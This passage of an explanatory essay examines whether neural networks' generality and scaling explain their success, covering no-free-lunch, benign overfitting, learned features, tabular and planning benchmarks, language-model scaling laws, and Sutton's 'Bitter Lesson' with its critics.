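Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is more general than any of these. To predict the next item in a sequence, it starts with every possible computer program, discards those whose output doesn't begin with the data so far, and gives each of the rest a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program 10 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. After 01010101, a short program that prints 01 forever has far more weight than a longer one that changes the pattern at the ninth digit, so the method predicts another 0.

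Solomonoff also proved that this method predicts well. Suppose the sequence consists of 0s and 1s, and a program K bits long could calculate the true probability of each next digit. Then the squared errors in the probabilities that Solomonoff induction assigns add up, on average, to at most about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence is. If K is 1,000, the total is at most 347, so the average squared error over a million predictions is below 0.0004.

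Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because any of the programs it considers may go on for years without printing the next digit, and no general procedure can tell whether that program ever will. It is a useful ideal for theorists, but it suggests that generality is a poor guide to what engineers will achieve.

### No free lunch

According to David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, if every possible way of assigning answers to inputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same expected accuracy on unseen inputs. This seems to rule out a best general method.

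For example, a forecaster might know Monday's and Tuesday's weather and have to predict Wednesday's. With two kinds of weather, there are eight possible three-day patterns. One rule is to predict the same weather as Tuesday's, and another is to predict the opposite.

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | dry | right | wrong |
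| dry | dry | wet | wrong | right |
| dry | wet | dry | wrong | right |
| dry | wet | wet | right | wrong |
| wet | dry | dry | right | wrong |
| wet | dry | wet | wrong | right |
| wet | wet | dry | wrong | right |
| wet | wet | wet | right | wrong |

Each rule is right for four of the eight patterns. A rule that also used Monday's weather would do no better, because each combination of Monday's and Tuesday's weather is followed by a dry Wednesday in one pattern and a wet Wednesday in another.

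In real weather the eight patterns aren't equally likely, since wet days tend to follow wet days. If Wednesday matches Tuesday 70% of the time, the first rule is right 70% of the time and the second 30%. So a method can be better on the problems that people actually have, even though the theorem shows that no method is better on average over all conceivable problems.

Those problems are a tiny and unusual selection. There are over a billion possible patterns of 30 wet or dry days, but only about a million computer programs shorter than 20 bits. Programs that short can therefore describe fewer than one pattern in a thousand, and the rest have much less regularity for a learner to use. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023), a paper on what Wolpert's result means for machine learning, argues that real problems mostly have structure that allows short descriptions, and that neural networks have an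 inductive bias towards it, meaning that they prefer rules with this structure over others that fit the data equally well.

That would explain how one kind of network could do well in many domains. But it would give networks an advantage over older methods only if those methods lacked a similar bias or had one that suited the world less well.

### Is deep learning's success at generalising unusual?

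Many researchers have thought that neural networks generalise, or cope with new cases, in a way that classical statistics can't explain. Large networks often have more weights than training examples. According to a traditional textbook, such a model will overfit, meaning that it will reproduce accidents in its training data and do badly on new data. In a well-known experiment from 2016, image-recognition networks learned random labels for their training images, yet the same kinds of network recognised new images well when trained on the correct labels.

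Wilson argues that this behaviour, called benign overfitting, is neither mysterious nor peculiar to networks. He reproduces it with a polynomial that has terms up to x¹⁵⁰. Training minimises the error on the data plus a penalty for each coefficient:

penalty = γ w₁² + γ² w₂² + γ³ w₃² + …

Here w₁ is the coefficient of x, w₂ that of x², and so on, and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty on the first term and 1,024 on the tenth. The polynomial therefore stays nearly straight if the data lie near a line, and uses its higher terms only when nothing simpler fits. It can still match pure noise exactly. In another of Wilson's tests, a 15th-degree polynomial with such a penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, on three problems and with every amount of data tested.

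Wilson treats double descent in the same way. As a network grows, its error on new cases may fall, then rise, and then fall again. The second fall surprised many people in 2019, but physicists had described the effect by 1989, and Wilson produces it with a linear model. Once a model has more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit the data perfectly, many settings fit equally well, and a larger model has a greater number of simple ones.

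An old type of formula explains why size alone does no harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model's expected error on new cases is at most

training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples and C is the size of the trained model in bits after compression, by a method chosen in advance. Suppose a model compresses to 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) and δ is 0.05. With 50,000 examples, its error on new cases is at most 24 percentage points above its training error, and with a million examples at most 5 points. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. A huge network can have a good guarantee if it compresses well, and so can a polynomial. Wilson cites a bound of this type for a network with millions of weights, which limits its error to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a test with ten kinds of small picture.

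This removes one reason for thinking that neural networks are fundamentally different from other methods. But Wilson gives others, and the most important is that neural networks learn their features.

### Fixed features and learned features

Most statistical methods predict with a weighted sum of features, f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … For a polynomial, the features are powers of the input, and for a Gaussian kernel, they are bell-shaped bumps. People choose the features before training, except perhaps for a setting or two such as the width of the bumps, and training adjusts only the weights. A neural network's last layer also computes a weighted sum, but training changes the features too, by adjusting the weights of all the earlier layers.

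Wilson gives the example of a program that estimates which way a face is turned. Photographs of two people facing the same way may have very different pixels, so a method that compares pixels will rate them as dissimilar. A trained network can give them similar activations in its later layers, because it has learned to represent the angle rather than the person's identity. It can then estimate an angle of 60 degrees even if all its training examples were at quite different angles, whereas a method that compares pixels would need examples close to 60 degrees.

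Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that learned features can save an enormous amount. His bound applies to functions that do not vary too sharply. A function can be written as a sum of waves, and adding up each wave's height times its frequency gives a number C. If C is finite and all the inputs lie within a distance r of the origin, there is a network with one layer of n units whose mean squared error is at most

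(2rC)² / n

Doubling the number of units halves this limit, regardless of the number of inputs. Barron also proved that no method with n fixed features can do as well on all such functions. With d inputs, the worst-case squared error of such a method can't fall faster than 1/n^(2/d).

With two inputs, these rates are the same. With 20 inputs, the rate for fixed features is 1/n^0.1. To cut the error to a tenth, the network needs ten times as many units, while the fixed-feature method needs at least 10 billion times as many features. The network does better because all its units can be chosen to suit the particular function, whereas the other method must use the same features for every function.

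Barron's result has limits. C may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and then the network needs exponentially many units too. Like the universal approximation theorem, the bound assumes the best possible weights, so it shows that networks can be much more compact, but not that training will find such networks. Someone who knows the problem well can also sometimes choose fixed features that suit it perfectly.

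Other methods can learn features too. Researchers have developed kernels that adapt to the data, and Wilson helped to develop "deep kernel learning", which puts a kernel method on top of a neural network. He thinks neural networks are a relatively efficient way to learn features when there are many inputs, though he says it isn't entirely clear why.

Image recognition fits this account, since networks replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT and HOG. Kernel methods were already universal approximators, but they could learn little from comparing photographs by their raw pixel values, which number about 150,000 in a small colour image. On ImageNet, networks beat the next best approach by enough to revive interest in the field.

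Wilson also sees a longer trend, from hand-designed features, to a different type of network for each kind of data, to transformers for nearly everything. A language model trained only to continue text can forecast numerical series competitively without further training. No kernel or regression method has shown such breadth. This breadth supports step 3 of the argument from generality in a way that universal approximation can't, because networks have shown it on real data.

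### Hanson's pipes and tables of data

Robin Hanson expected much less of deep learning in his 2016 essay *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*. He compared it to an invention that makes pipes cheaper. The gains could be huge if the invention worked for all pipes. But if it worked only for the very largest, it would produce impressive demonstrations and limited gains, because most of the value of pipes lies in small ones.

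Hanson thought that deep learning worked best with plentiful data and needed skilled staff, while most of the value of prediction came from using simple methods on small, simple datasets. He quoted a computer scientist who said that most firms hoping for advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". People who knew the business had told him that in most areas the new methods produced less net value than the old ones, and that the fashion for them distracted firms from deciding what to predict and tidying their records.

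A well-known 2013 estimate put 47% of American jobs at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson replied that if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, that would still be within the historical range for automation, and that it would take about ten more changes of that size to exceed that range. He concluded that the AI boom must soon bust to the extent that it rested on such grand hopes.

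Many people saw deep learning as one more prediction method. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) describes it as "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns", at least as people mainly used it then.

Tables of data are a good test of Hanson's premise, since most of a firm's records are in tables. Gradient-boosted decision trees were the leading method for such data for about 20 years. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a flat is larger than 50 square metres, with one prediction for each combination of answers. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, fitting each tree to the errors left by the previous ones. If the trees so far predict a rent of 900 and the true rent is 1,000, boosting fits the next tree to the difference of 100.

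Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared tree-based models with four kinds of neural network on 45 datasets, training on up to 10,000 rows of each. They tried about 400 settings of each method per dataset. The tree-based models performed better whether the researchers allowed a few settings or hundreds, and trained faster.

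The researchers then altered the data to find out why. When they smoothed the answers in the training data by blending each with those of similar cases, the trees became much less accurate, but the networks' accuracy hardly changed. The trees had evidently been using sharp, irregular patterns that the networks missed. Useless columns also harmed ordinary networks more than they harmed trees. Such a network doesn't favor age or income alone over a blend like 0.6 × age + 0.8 × income, so it has to learn from the data that the columns mean different things. Trees split on one column at a time and can leave the useless ones out.

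In 2022, neural networks did not improve on older methods in every domain. Tree-based methods had a better inductive bias for a very common kind of data, so Hanson's claim about small pipes still looked sound.

A different way of using networks changed this. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN, a transformer trained on about 100 million artificial tables. A program generated each table from random cause-and-effect relationships, hid some of the answers, and had the transformer predict them from the rest of the table. This training took two weeks on eight graphics chips. TabPFN has in effect learned a statistical method, because a user can give it a real table it has never seen and it fills in the missing answers in one pass, without changing its weights.

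Hollmann and colleagues compared methods on 29 classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, scoring the worst method on each dataset 0 and the best 1. After tuning, TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, averaged 0.822. This scale exaggerates small differences, because the best and worst methods are always a full point apart, however close their results. The difference in speed is easier to interpret. TabPFN needed 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours.

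People still supplied much of the inductive bias. They wrote the program that generates the artificial tables, and decision trees are among the rules it uses to connect causes to effects. The network therefore learned some of what made trees successful from its training data, much as Stockfish's network learned human chess knowledge.

Other comparisons mostly confirm the shift. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) had already found that an early TabPFN did best on average among 19 methods on 176 datasets, even though it could use only about 3,000 rows. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 they considered realistic and sound. On those, ordinary networks matched or beat boosted trees when the researchers tuned the networks and averaged several versions, and pretrained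 models like TabPFN did best on small datasets. Combining networks and trees worked better than using either alone.

The pretrained models did less well on harder data. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 methods on 142 datasets, including some on which a model must predict for a group absent from its training data, such as patients at a new hospital. A pretrained model was clearly the best on half of the datasets and tied with the best alternative on another fifth. The older approaches clearly won on the remaining 42, often ones with new groups or more than 100,000 rows. These failures are more credible because several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN.

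Results also vary between fields. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a later version of TabPFN beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers default, and on six of seven for predicting how much lenders lose. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no such advantage for medical records.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) gives the latest standings. Pretrained models and automated systems that combine many methods hold the top ten places in TabArena. Conventional networks that people have tuned and combined still get the best results on the largest tables and on those that require predictions for new groups or later dates. Boosted trees no longer lead in any of these categories.

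Hanson's premise therefore holds up poorly today. He compared deep learning to an invention for the largest pipes, but the newest networks do best on small tables, where they run in seconds with their default settings. The boom has also lasted through the ten years since his essay. But Hanson was right that much of the work lies outside the prediction method, since no version of TabPFN can decide what a firm should predict or collect the records it needs.

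### Planning heuristics

Planning is a second, more direct test, because the argument from generality begins with learned heuristics. *Return to Tradition* (Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2024) compared classical statistical methods with graph neural networks, which pass numbers between linked items. Both learned to estimate the number of steps to the goal.

The classical version starts by turning a planning problem into a diagram. In Blocksworld, each block, fact and goal gets a point, and lines connect each fact or goal to the blocks it involves. Every point has a label, such as "block" or "goal not yet achieved". A simple procedure called the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm then relabels every point four times, and each new label combines the old one with the labels of the points connected to it. The program counts how often each label occurs. One of these counts is the number of blocks that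 are correctly on the table and have the correct block on top of them. Regression then finds a weight for each count.

For each of ten domains, Chen and colleagues trained a separate heuristic on the shortest plans for at most 99 small problems. They tested each heuristic on 90 more problems from its domain, many of them much larger. All the programs below except LAMA used the same greedy search.

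| Program | Problems solved out of 900 |
|---|---|
| LAMA, no learning | 557 |
| Gaussian process regression on the counts | 502 |
| Support vector regression on the counts | 490.6 |
| h_FF, no learning | 430 |
| GOOSE, a graph network (better of two versions) | 413.2 |
| Muninn, another graph network | 365 |
| Support vector regression with a Gaussian kernel | 238.4 |

The fractions are averages over five training runs. Gaussian process regression and the better version of support vector regression both use a plain weighted sum of the counts, and they beat every network. On an ordinary processor, Gaussian process regression trained in an average of 3.8 seconds and support vector regression in 0.2, while the GOOSE networks took 34 to 77 seconds on a graphics chip.

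Chen and colleagues proved that the counts can distinguish exactly the same problems as a graph network working on the same diagram, so the networks didn't do worse because they could represent less. Regression solved half as many problems when a Gaussian kernel let it fit far more complicated functions of the counts, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. They also give little weight to a universal approximation theorem for graph networks, because it requires layers of exponential size and doesn't cover performance on new problems.

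Learning features was also less useful in this test. The planning language already lists the relevant objects and facts, so nobody had to extract them from pixels, and the Weisfeiler-Leman procedure automatically turns them into suitable features. People designed that procedure for graphs in general, so regression didn't need new hand-built features for each domain.

Networks have since improved. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a graph network in a cycle like AlphaZero's, in which the network's estimates guided a search and the network then learned from the problems the search solved. After training on Blocksworld problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the network could solve problems with 488 blocks without search, by taking the action it rated highest at each step.

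The network used in this way did better than the published results for the Weisfeiler-Leman counts in seven of the ten domains. On average it solved 62% of the problems, compared with 57% for the counts and about 62% for LAMA. It did much worse than LAMA in Rovers and Satellite, where neither the counts nor this type of network can tell some problems apart.

The comparison between the two learning methods was uneven, because the researchers took the scores for the counts from earlier work. The network also trained for 12 hours and generated its own examples, while regression had learned within seconds from plans another program supplied. The network's lead may come as much from the extra computation and data as from the network itself.

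## What did neural networks gain from more computing power and data?

Neural networks' prediction errors have shrunk steadily with more computing power and data, at a rate researchers can often forecast. Scaling has also enabled a single language model to do many kinds of tasks, which no older statistical method could do at any size.

A defender of the argument from generality can use this to answer the comparison with regression. Regression may apply to as many problems as neural networks do, but a thousand times as much data and computing power affects the two very differently.

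### Power laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to experiments to relate a system's error to its resources. The usual form is a power law plus a constant:

error = E + A / x^α

Here x is the amount of some resource, such as training examples, and E is the error that would remain however large x became. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as x grows. Halving that part of the error takes four times as many examples if α is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if α is 0.1.

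Older methods often follow the same formula, so their comparison with neural networks depends on the values of E and α. Suppose a statistician uses a straight line to predict rents from floor area, but rents level off for very large flats. After a fairly small amount of data, the line fits this curve about as well as any straight line can. E is therefore high, and data on another million flats would barely help.

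The k-nearest-neighbour method has the opposite problem. By Stone's theorem its E is as low as any method's, but its α can be tiny. For functions whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit, the worst-case α is 2/(d + 2), where d is the number of inputs. This is 0.5 with two inputs but only about 0.02 with 100. At that rate, halving the excess error takes about 2 million billion times as many examples.

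No method can beat that exponent in the worst case, so neural networks can improve faster only on data with structure they can exploit. Only experiments can establish how much of this structure photographs and text have.

### What tenfold computing power buys

For language models, the error in these formulas is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

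In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of 0.05, so ten times as much computation cut it by 11%. The shape of the network mattered little. A network with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

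The 2020 formula had no constant E, so it implied that error could fall almost to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that it must eventually fail, since nobody can predict text perfectly. They recommended using most of any extra computation for larger networks. For ten times the computation, they advised about 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, most developers of very large models followed this pattern and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens regardless of the model's size.

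Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that the number of weights and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in computation. The earlier team had shrunk the step size on the same schedule in every run, whatever its length, which made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it was.

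To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, more than four times as much. It predicted text better than Gopher in every category the researchers tested, from legal opinions to film subtitles.

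Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found a mistake in one of the 2022 formulas. The program that fitted it had stopped too early. They recovered the data from a published graph and obtained

loss = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, this gives a loss of 1.97. Ten times as much computation would allow 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much text, and the loss would fall to 1.92.

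The total loss falls only slightly because most of it is the constant, which no amount of scaling can remove. The part above the constant falls by a third, from about 0.16 to 0.10. The small gain on each token also compounds, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model would give the actual text a probability about 200 times as high as the smaller model would. Still, each further tenfold increase in computation removes only a third of what is left, so halving the removable part takes about 50 times as much computation.

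### What has changed since 2022

Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per weight, and the corrected formula supports roughly that ratio as the best use of a fixed amount of training computation. But a smaller model takes less computation to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train one on far more text. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, for example, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. Training a model of that size on that much text would take 22% more computation than training Chinchilla, and the 2024 formula gives it a slightly higher loss, 2.02. But it would need only about a ninth as much computation to write each token.

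Developers also use computing power in ways that these formulas don't cover. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are trained by attempting problems that a program can grade, and they then write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to how much these two methods help.

Researchers have also found power laws outside text. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) lists results for images, video and mathematics, but adds that nobody has established why the loss follows a power law. Without an explanation, forecasters have only the trend itself as a reason to expect it to continue beyond the sizes tested.

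The supply of text may also run out. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion weights would need 216 trillion tokens to make the best use of its training computation. Epoch AI, the research group behind the 2024 correction, estimated that all public human-written text amounts to around 300 trillion tokens.

### The ImageNet result of 2012

Image recognition allows a fairly direct comparison between neural networks and older methods at large scale. In the annual ImageNet contest, each entry offered five labels for a photograph and made an error if none was right. Entrants could train on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The best entries had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

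In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%. Its nearest rival, from a team at the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%. The rival combined several classifiers that used hand-designed features, including SIFT, and did slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The Toronto team trained on some extra photographs, but these explain little of the gap, since its error rate without them was 16.4%.

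A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights at every position in an image, so what it learns about an ear in one corner also works in the others. Shlegeris noted that this design was about 20 years old when it succeeded on ImageNet. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast, he named LSTMs, a design for text and other sequences, as another case of a long delay before success.

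Much of the change in those 20 years was in scale. A well-known convolutional network from 1998 that read handwritten digits had about 60,000 weights. AlexNet had 60 million and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The Toronto team also used newer techniques, including one that switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, so scale doesn't account for all of the improvement.

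Nobody could be sure that convolutional networks would improve so much with a thousand times as many weights until somebody tried it. The reply from scaling is therefore stronger than the argument from generality, but the evidence for it comes only after larger networks have been tried.

### Counting words on the same scale

Before neural networks took over, the usual language model was an n-gram model, which counts sequences of words. A version that uses sequences of five estimates the probability of the next word as

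(number of times the last four words were followed by this word) / (number of times the last four words appeared)

In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built such models from up to 2 trillion words and punctuation marks, mostly from web pages. They used the models to choose between possible translations, and the translations kept improving as they added text, up to the largest collection they tried. By some measures, the largest model was bigger than GPT-3.

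| | Google's n-gram model (2007) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2 trillion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| Size | 300 billion word sequences, with their counts | 175 billion weights |
| Training | counts each sequence | adjusts all the weights, over and over |
| Main use | ranking possible translations | translation, questions, summaries, code and more |

Both programs estimate what comes next, so neither the task nor the amount of text explains why only GPT-3 acquired such a range of abilities.

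One reason is that an n-gram model counts each phrase separately, so its counts for one phrase don't improve its predictions after similar phrases. Suppose the training text often contains "the vet examined the dog" but never "the vet inspected the". The model has no count for the second phrase, so it drops the earliest words until the remaining phrase is one that appears in the text, perhaps "inspected the", which is usually followed by "damage" or "site". It doesn't use its counts for "the vet examined the", which would have favored "dog".

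More text solves this problem very slowly. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows over 300 billion trillion five-word sequences, and 2 trillion words of text can contain at most one in 150 billion of them. Most of the sequences are nonsense, but so many make sense that a new document is full of phrases no earlier document contains.

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, which training adjusts. Words that occur in similar places end up with similar lists. Suppose the lists have only two numbers:

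| Word | List |
|---|---|
| examined | 0.9, 0.1 |
| inspected | 0.8, 0.2 |
| painted | 0.1, 0.9 |

Suppose too that the network scores "dog" as the next noun by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. When it trains on "the vet examined the dog", gradient descent raises the two weights in proportion to the numbers for "examined", 0.9 and 0.1. If the weights rise by those amounts, the score for "dog" rises by 0.82 after "examined", by 0.74 after "inspected", which wasn't in the example, and by only 0.18 after "painted". Real networks use lists of thousands of numbers, and their later layers do the same for phrases and whole passages.

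Engineers found ways to share some information in n-gram models, for instance by automatically sorting words into classes. But a five-word model also can't use anything before the last four words. If a passage asks for the capital of Peru and continues "The capital city is", the model can't use the word "Peru" to predict what comes next.

In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues removed this limit with infini-gram, which indexes 5 trillion tokens and looks up the longest match for the preceding text. It picked the right next token 47% of the time, and combining it with neural language models improved their predictions. Counting therefore kept getting better with more data. But when the wording is new, the longest match is short, so infini-gram has little context on which to base its prediction.

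### How one program came to do many tasks

In 2018 the standard way to use a large language model had two stages. In pretraining, a network learned to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, engineers adjusted its weights on thousands of labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Fine-tuning a pretrained network needed far less labelled data than starting from random weights, but it produced a separate network for each task, much as DeepMind had trained a separate AlphaZero for each game.

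GPT-3 made the second stage unnecessary for many tasks. A user could type "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, apple:" and the model would continue with "pomme". Its weights stayed the same, but the examples in the input changed its activations and therefore the probabilities of the next token. Pretraining encourages this ability because documents are full of patterns that continue. A model that identifies a list of French translations from its first entries can predict the rest better.

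Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs trained on the same text. The LSTMs did as well on tokens near the beginning of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good prediction depends on using more of the preceding text. Learning from a prompt requires the same ability. So the argument from scaling applies to particular designs and doesn't automatically extend to every neural network.

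Chinchilla answered more questions correctly when its prompt included examples. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, it answered 16.6% correctly with no examples, 31.5% with five and 35.5% with 64. Examples about other subjects can't have supplied the missing facts, so they must mainly have helped the model use what it had learned in pretraining. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, five examples raised its score from 67.0% to 73.2%, but its score with 64 was slightly lower than with five.

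Hoffmann and colleagues also report scores on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to astronomy. Each model saw five examples per subject. Random guessing would score 25%, and the test's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 60.0% |
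| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 67.6% |

Chinchilla's score in March 2022 was already above the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected for June 2023. It was hard to tell from the loss what a model would be able to do, though the loss itself may be predictable. Chinchilla even did worse than Gopher in a few subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Scale explains only part of the differences in the table. Gopher used only 1.6 times as much training computation as GPT-3 but scored 16 points higher, probably in part because DeepMind had selected its training text more carefully.

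These general systems were not yet as good as specialised ones. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short description, Chinchilla scored 80.8% without examples in its prompt, while the best network trained specifically for the test scored 93.9%. A year later, GPT-4 scored 95.3% with ten examples.

Neural networks could already be trained for many different tasks, but pretraining produced single models that could each do many tasks. Regression and n-gram models never led to such general systems. This breadth depended on an enormous supply of text in which people had already written down how to do things, so it doesn't guarantee similar breadth in areas with no such record.

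### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known argument for relying on scale is by Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he describes a pattern with four parts:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress later levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way.
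4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts more computing power into search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who assumes a fixed amount of it can improve a program only by adding knowledge. But over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers had hoped a different approach would win.

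He gives four main examples. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and how each tends to appear in the audio. Neural networks later did better still. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT.

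Sutton's second lesson is that researchers should build into a program only the methods that can discover the contents of minds, such as ideas about space and objects, and let the program make the discoveries itself. He argues that these contents are endlessly complex because the world is.

Sutton's essay supports methods that can use more computation over programs that depend on human knowledge. People often cite it in favour of neural networks, but Sutton names search beside learning as one of the "two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily". His examples include Deep Blue, in which he notes that learning played little part, and hidden Markov models, an older statistical method. The essay therefore doesn't favour learning over search, or neural networks over all other statistical methods. Jones's experiments with Hex fit this reading, since extra training could replace some search and both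 were useful ways to use computing power.

### Where the human effort went

Some of Sutton's examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about computing, points out that Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions per second but also evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a column blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might clear the way by capturing an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov.

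Nielsen also objects that Sutton claims some methods are "ultimately" the most effective without saying when. He guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. If he is right, Sutton's lesson would not have helped anyone trying to beat Kasparov that year.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argues that learning moves human effort elsewhere rather than removing it. People designed convolutional networks around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. They also choose a suitable network for each problem, and collect and label the examples. Brooks thinks that anyone who counts only the knowledge people no longer write into the program is ignoring most of the human effort involved.

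His other objections concern efficiency. A person may learn from a few examples what a network learns from millions. Only large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was slowing down. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

In 2020, Google researchers effectively tested the point about convolutional networks with the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and has to learn from data most of what a convolutional network's design provides. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it scored a few percentage points lower than comparable convolutional networks, but after pretraining on 300 million photographs it scored higher. Sutton was right that data could replace the built-in knowledge, though this took a lot of resources, as Brooks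 had said it would.

Brooks was also right that cheaper chips alone would not sustain the trend, but it continued. Training GPT-3 took over 600,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet eight years earlier. Doubling every two years would have given only a 16-fold increase. The rest came mainly from much larger budgets, longer training and chips designed for this kind of arithmetic. Budgets can't grow at that rate indefinitely. Sutton's explanation rests on falling prices, so it covers only part of recent progress.

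### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that many people use the essay to justify scaling up these models. Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge and improve as people supply more of it. He expects them to reach the limits of human data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. That would make them another case in which relying on human knowledge wins only at first.

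Sutton's main criticism is that predicting text doesn't give a language model a goal. The model learns what a person would say next, while an animal learns what will happen if it acts and can check its expectation against the result. Sutton also objects that a language model stops learning once people start using it. An employee, by contrast, learns particular clients' habits over months, and nobody could have put all of that into the training data beforehand.

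Patel replied that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and that a model trained on human text is a good starting point for learning by trial and error. Without that start, he said, a system might never solve a hard problem and so never earn a reward. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because a program can calculate the consequences of its assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He also said that starting from human knowledge has always worked badly in practice, because researchers become locked into it.

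The evidence that neural networks can do without human data is mixed. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo without learning from human games. But DeepSeek-R1's training started from a model that had already learned from human text, and nobody has yet matched the breadth of such models with a system that learned from experience alone.

In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton has since argued that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones. He says a model that only generates text lacks the evaluation step, but he credits systems that can test their results, including AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code, with "true creativity and true discovery".

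In 2026 Rich Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they hope to build a network with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. A major obstacle is that training a network on something new often damages what it learned before, but Sutton thinks this problem can be solved.

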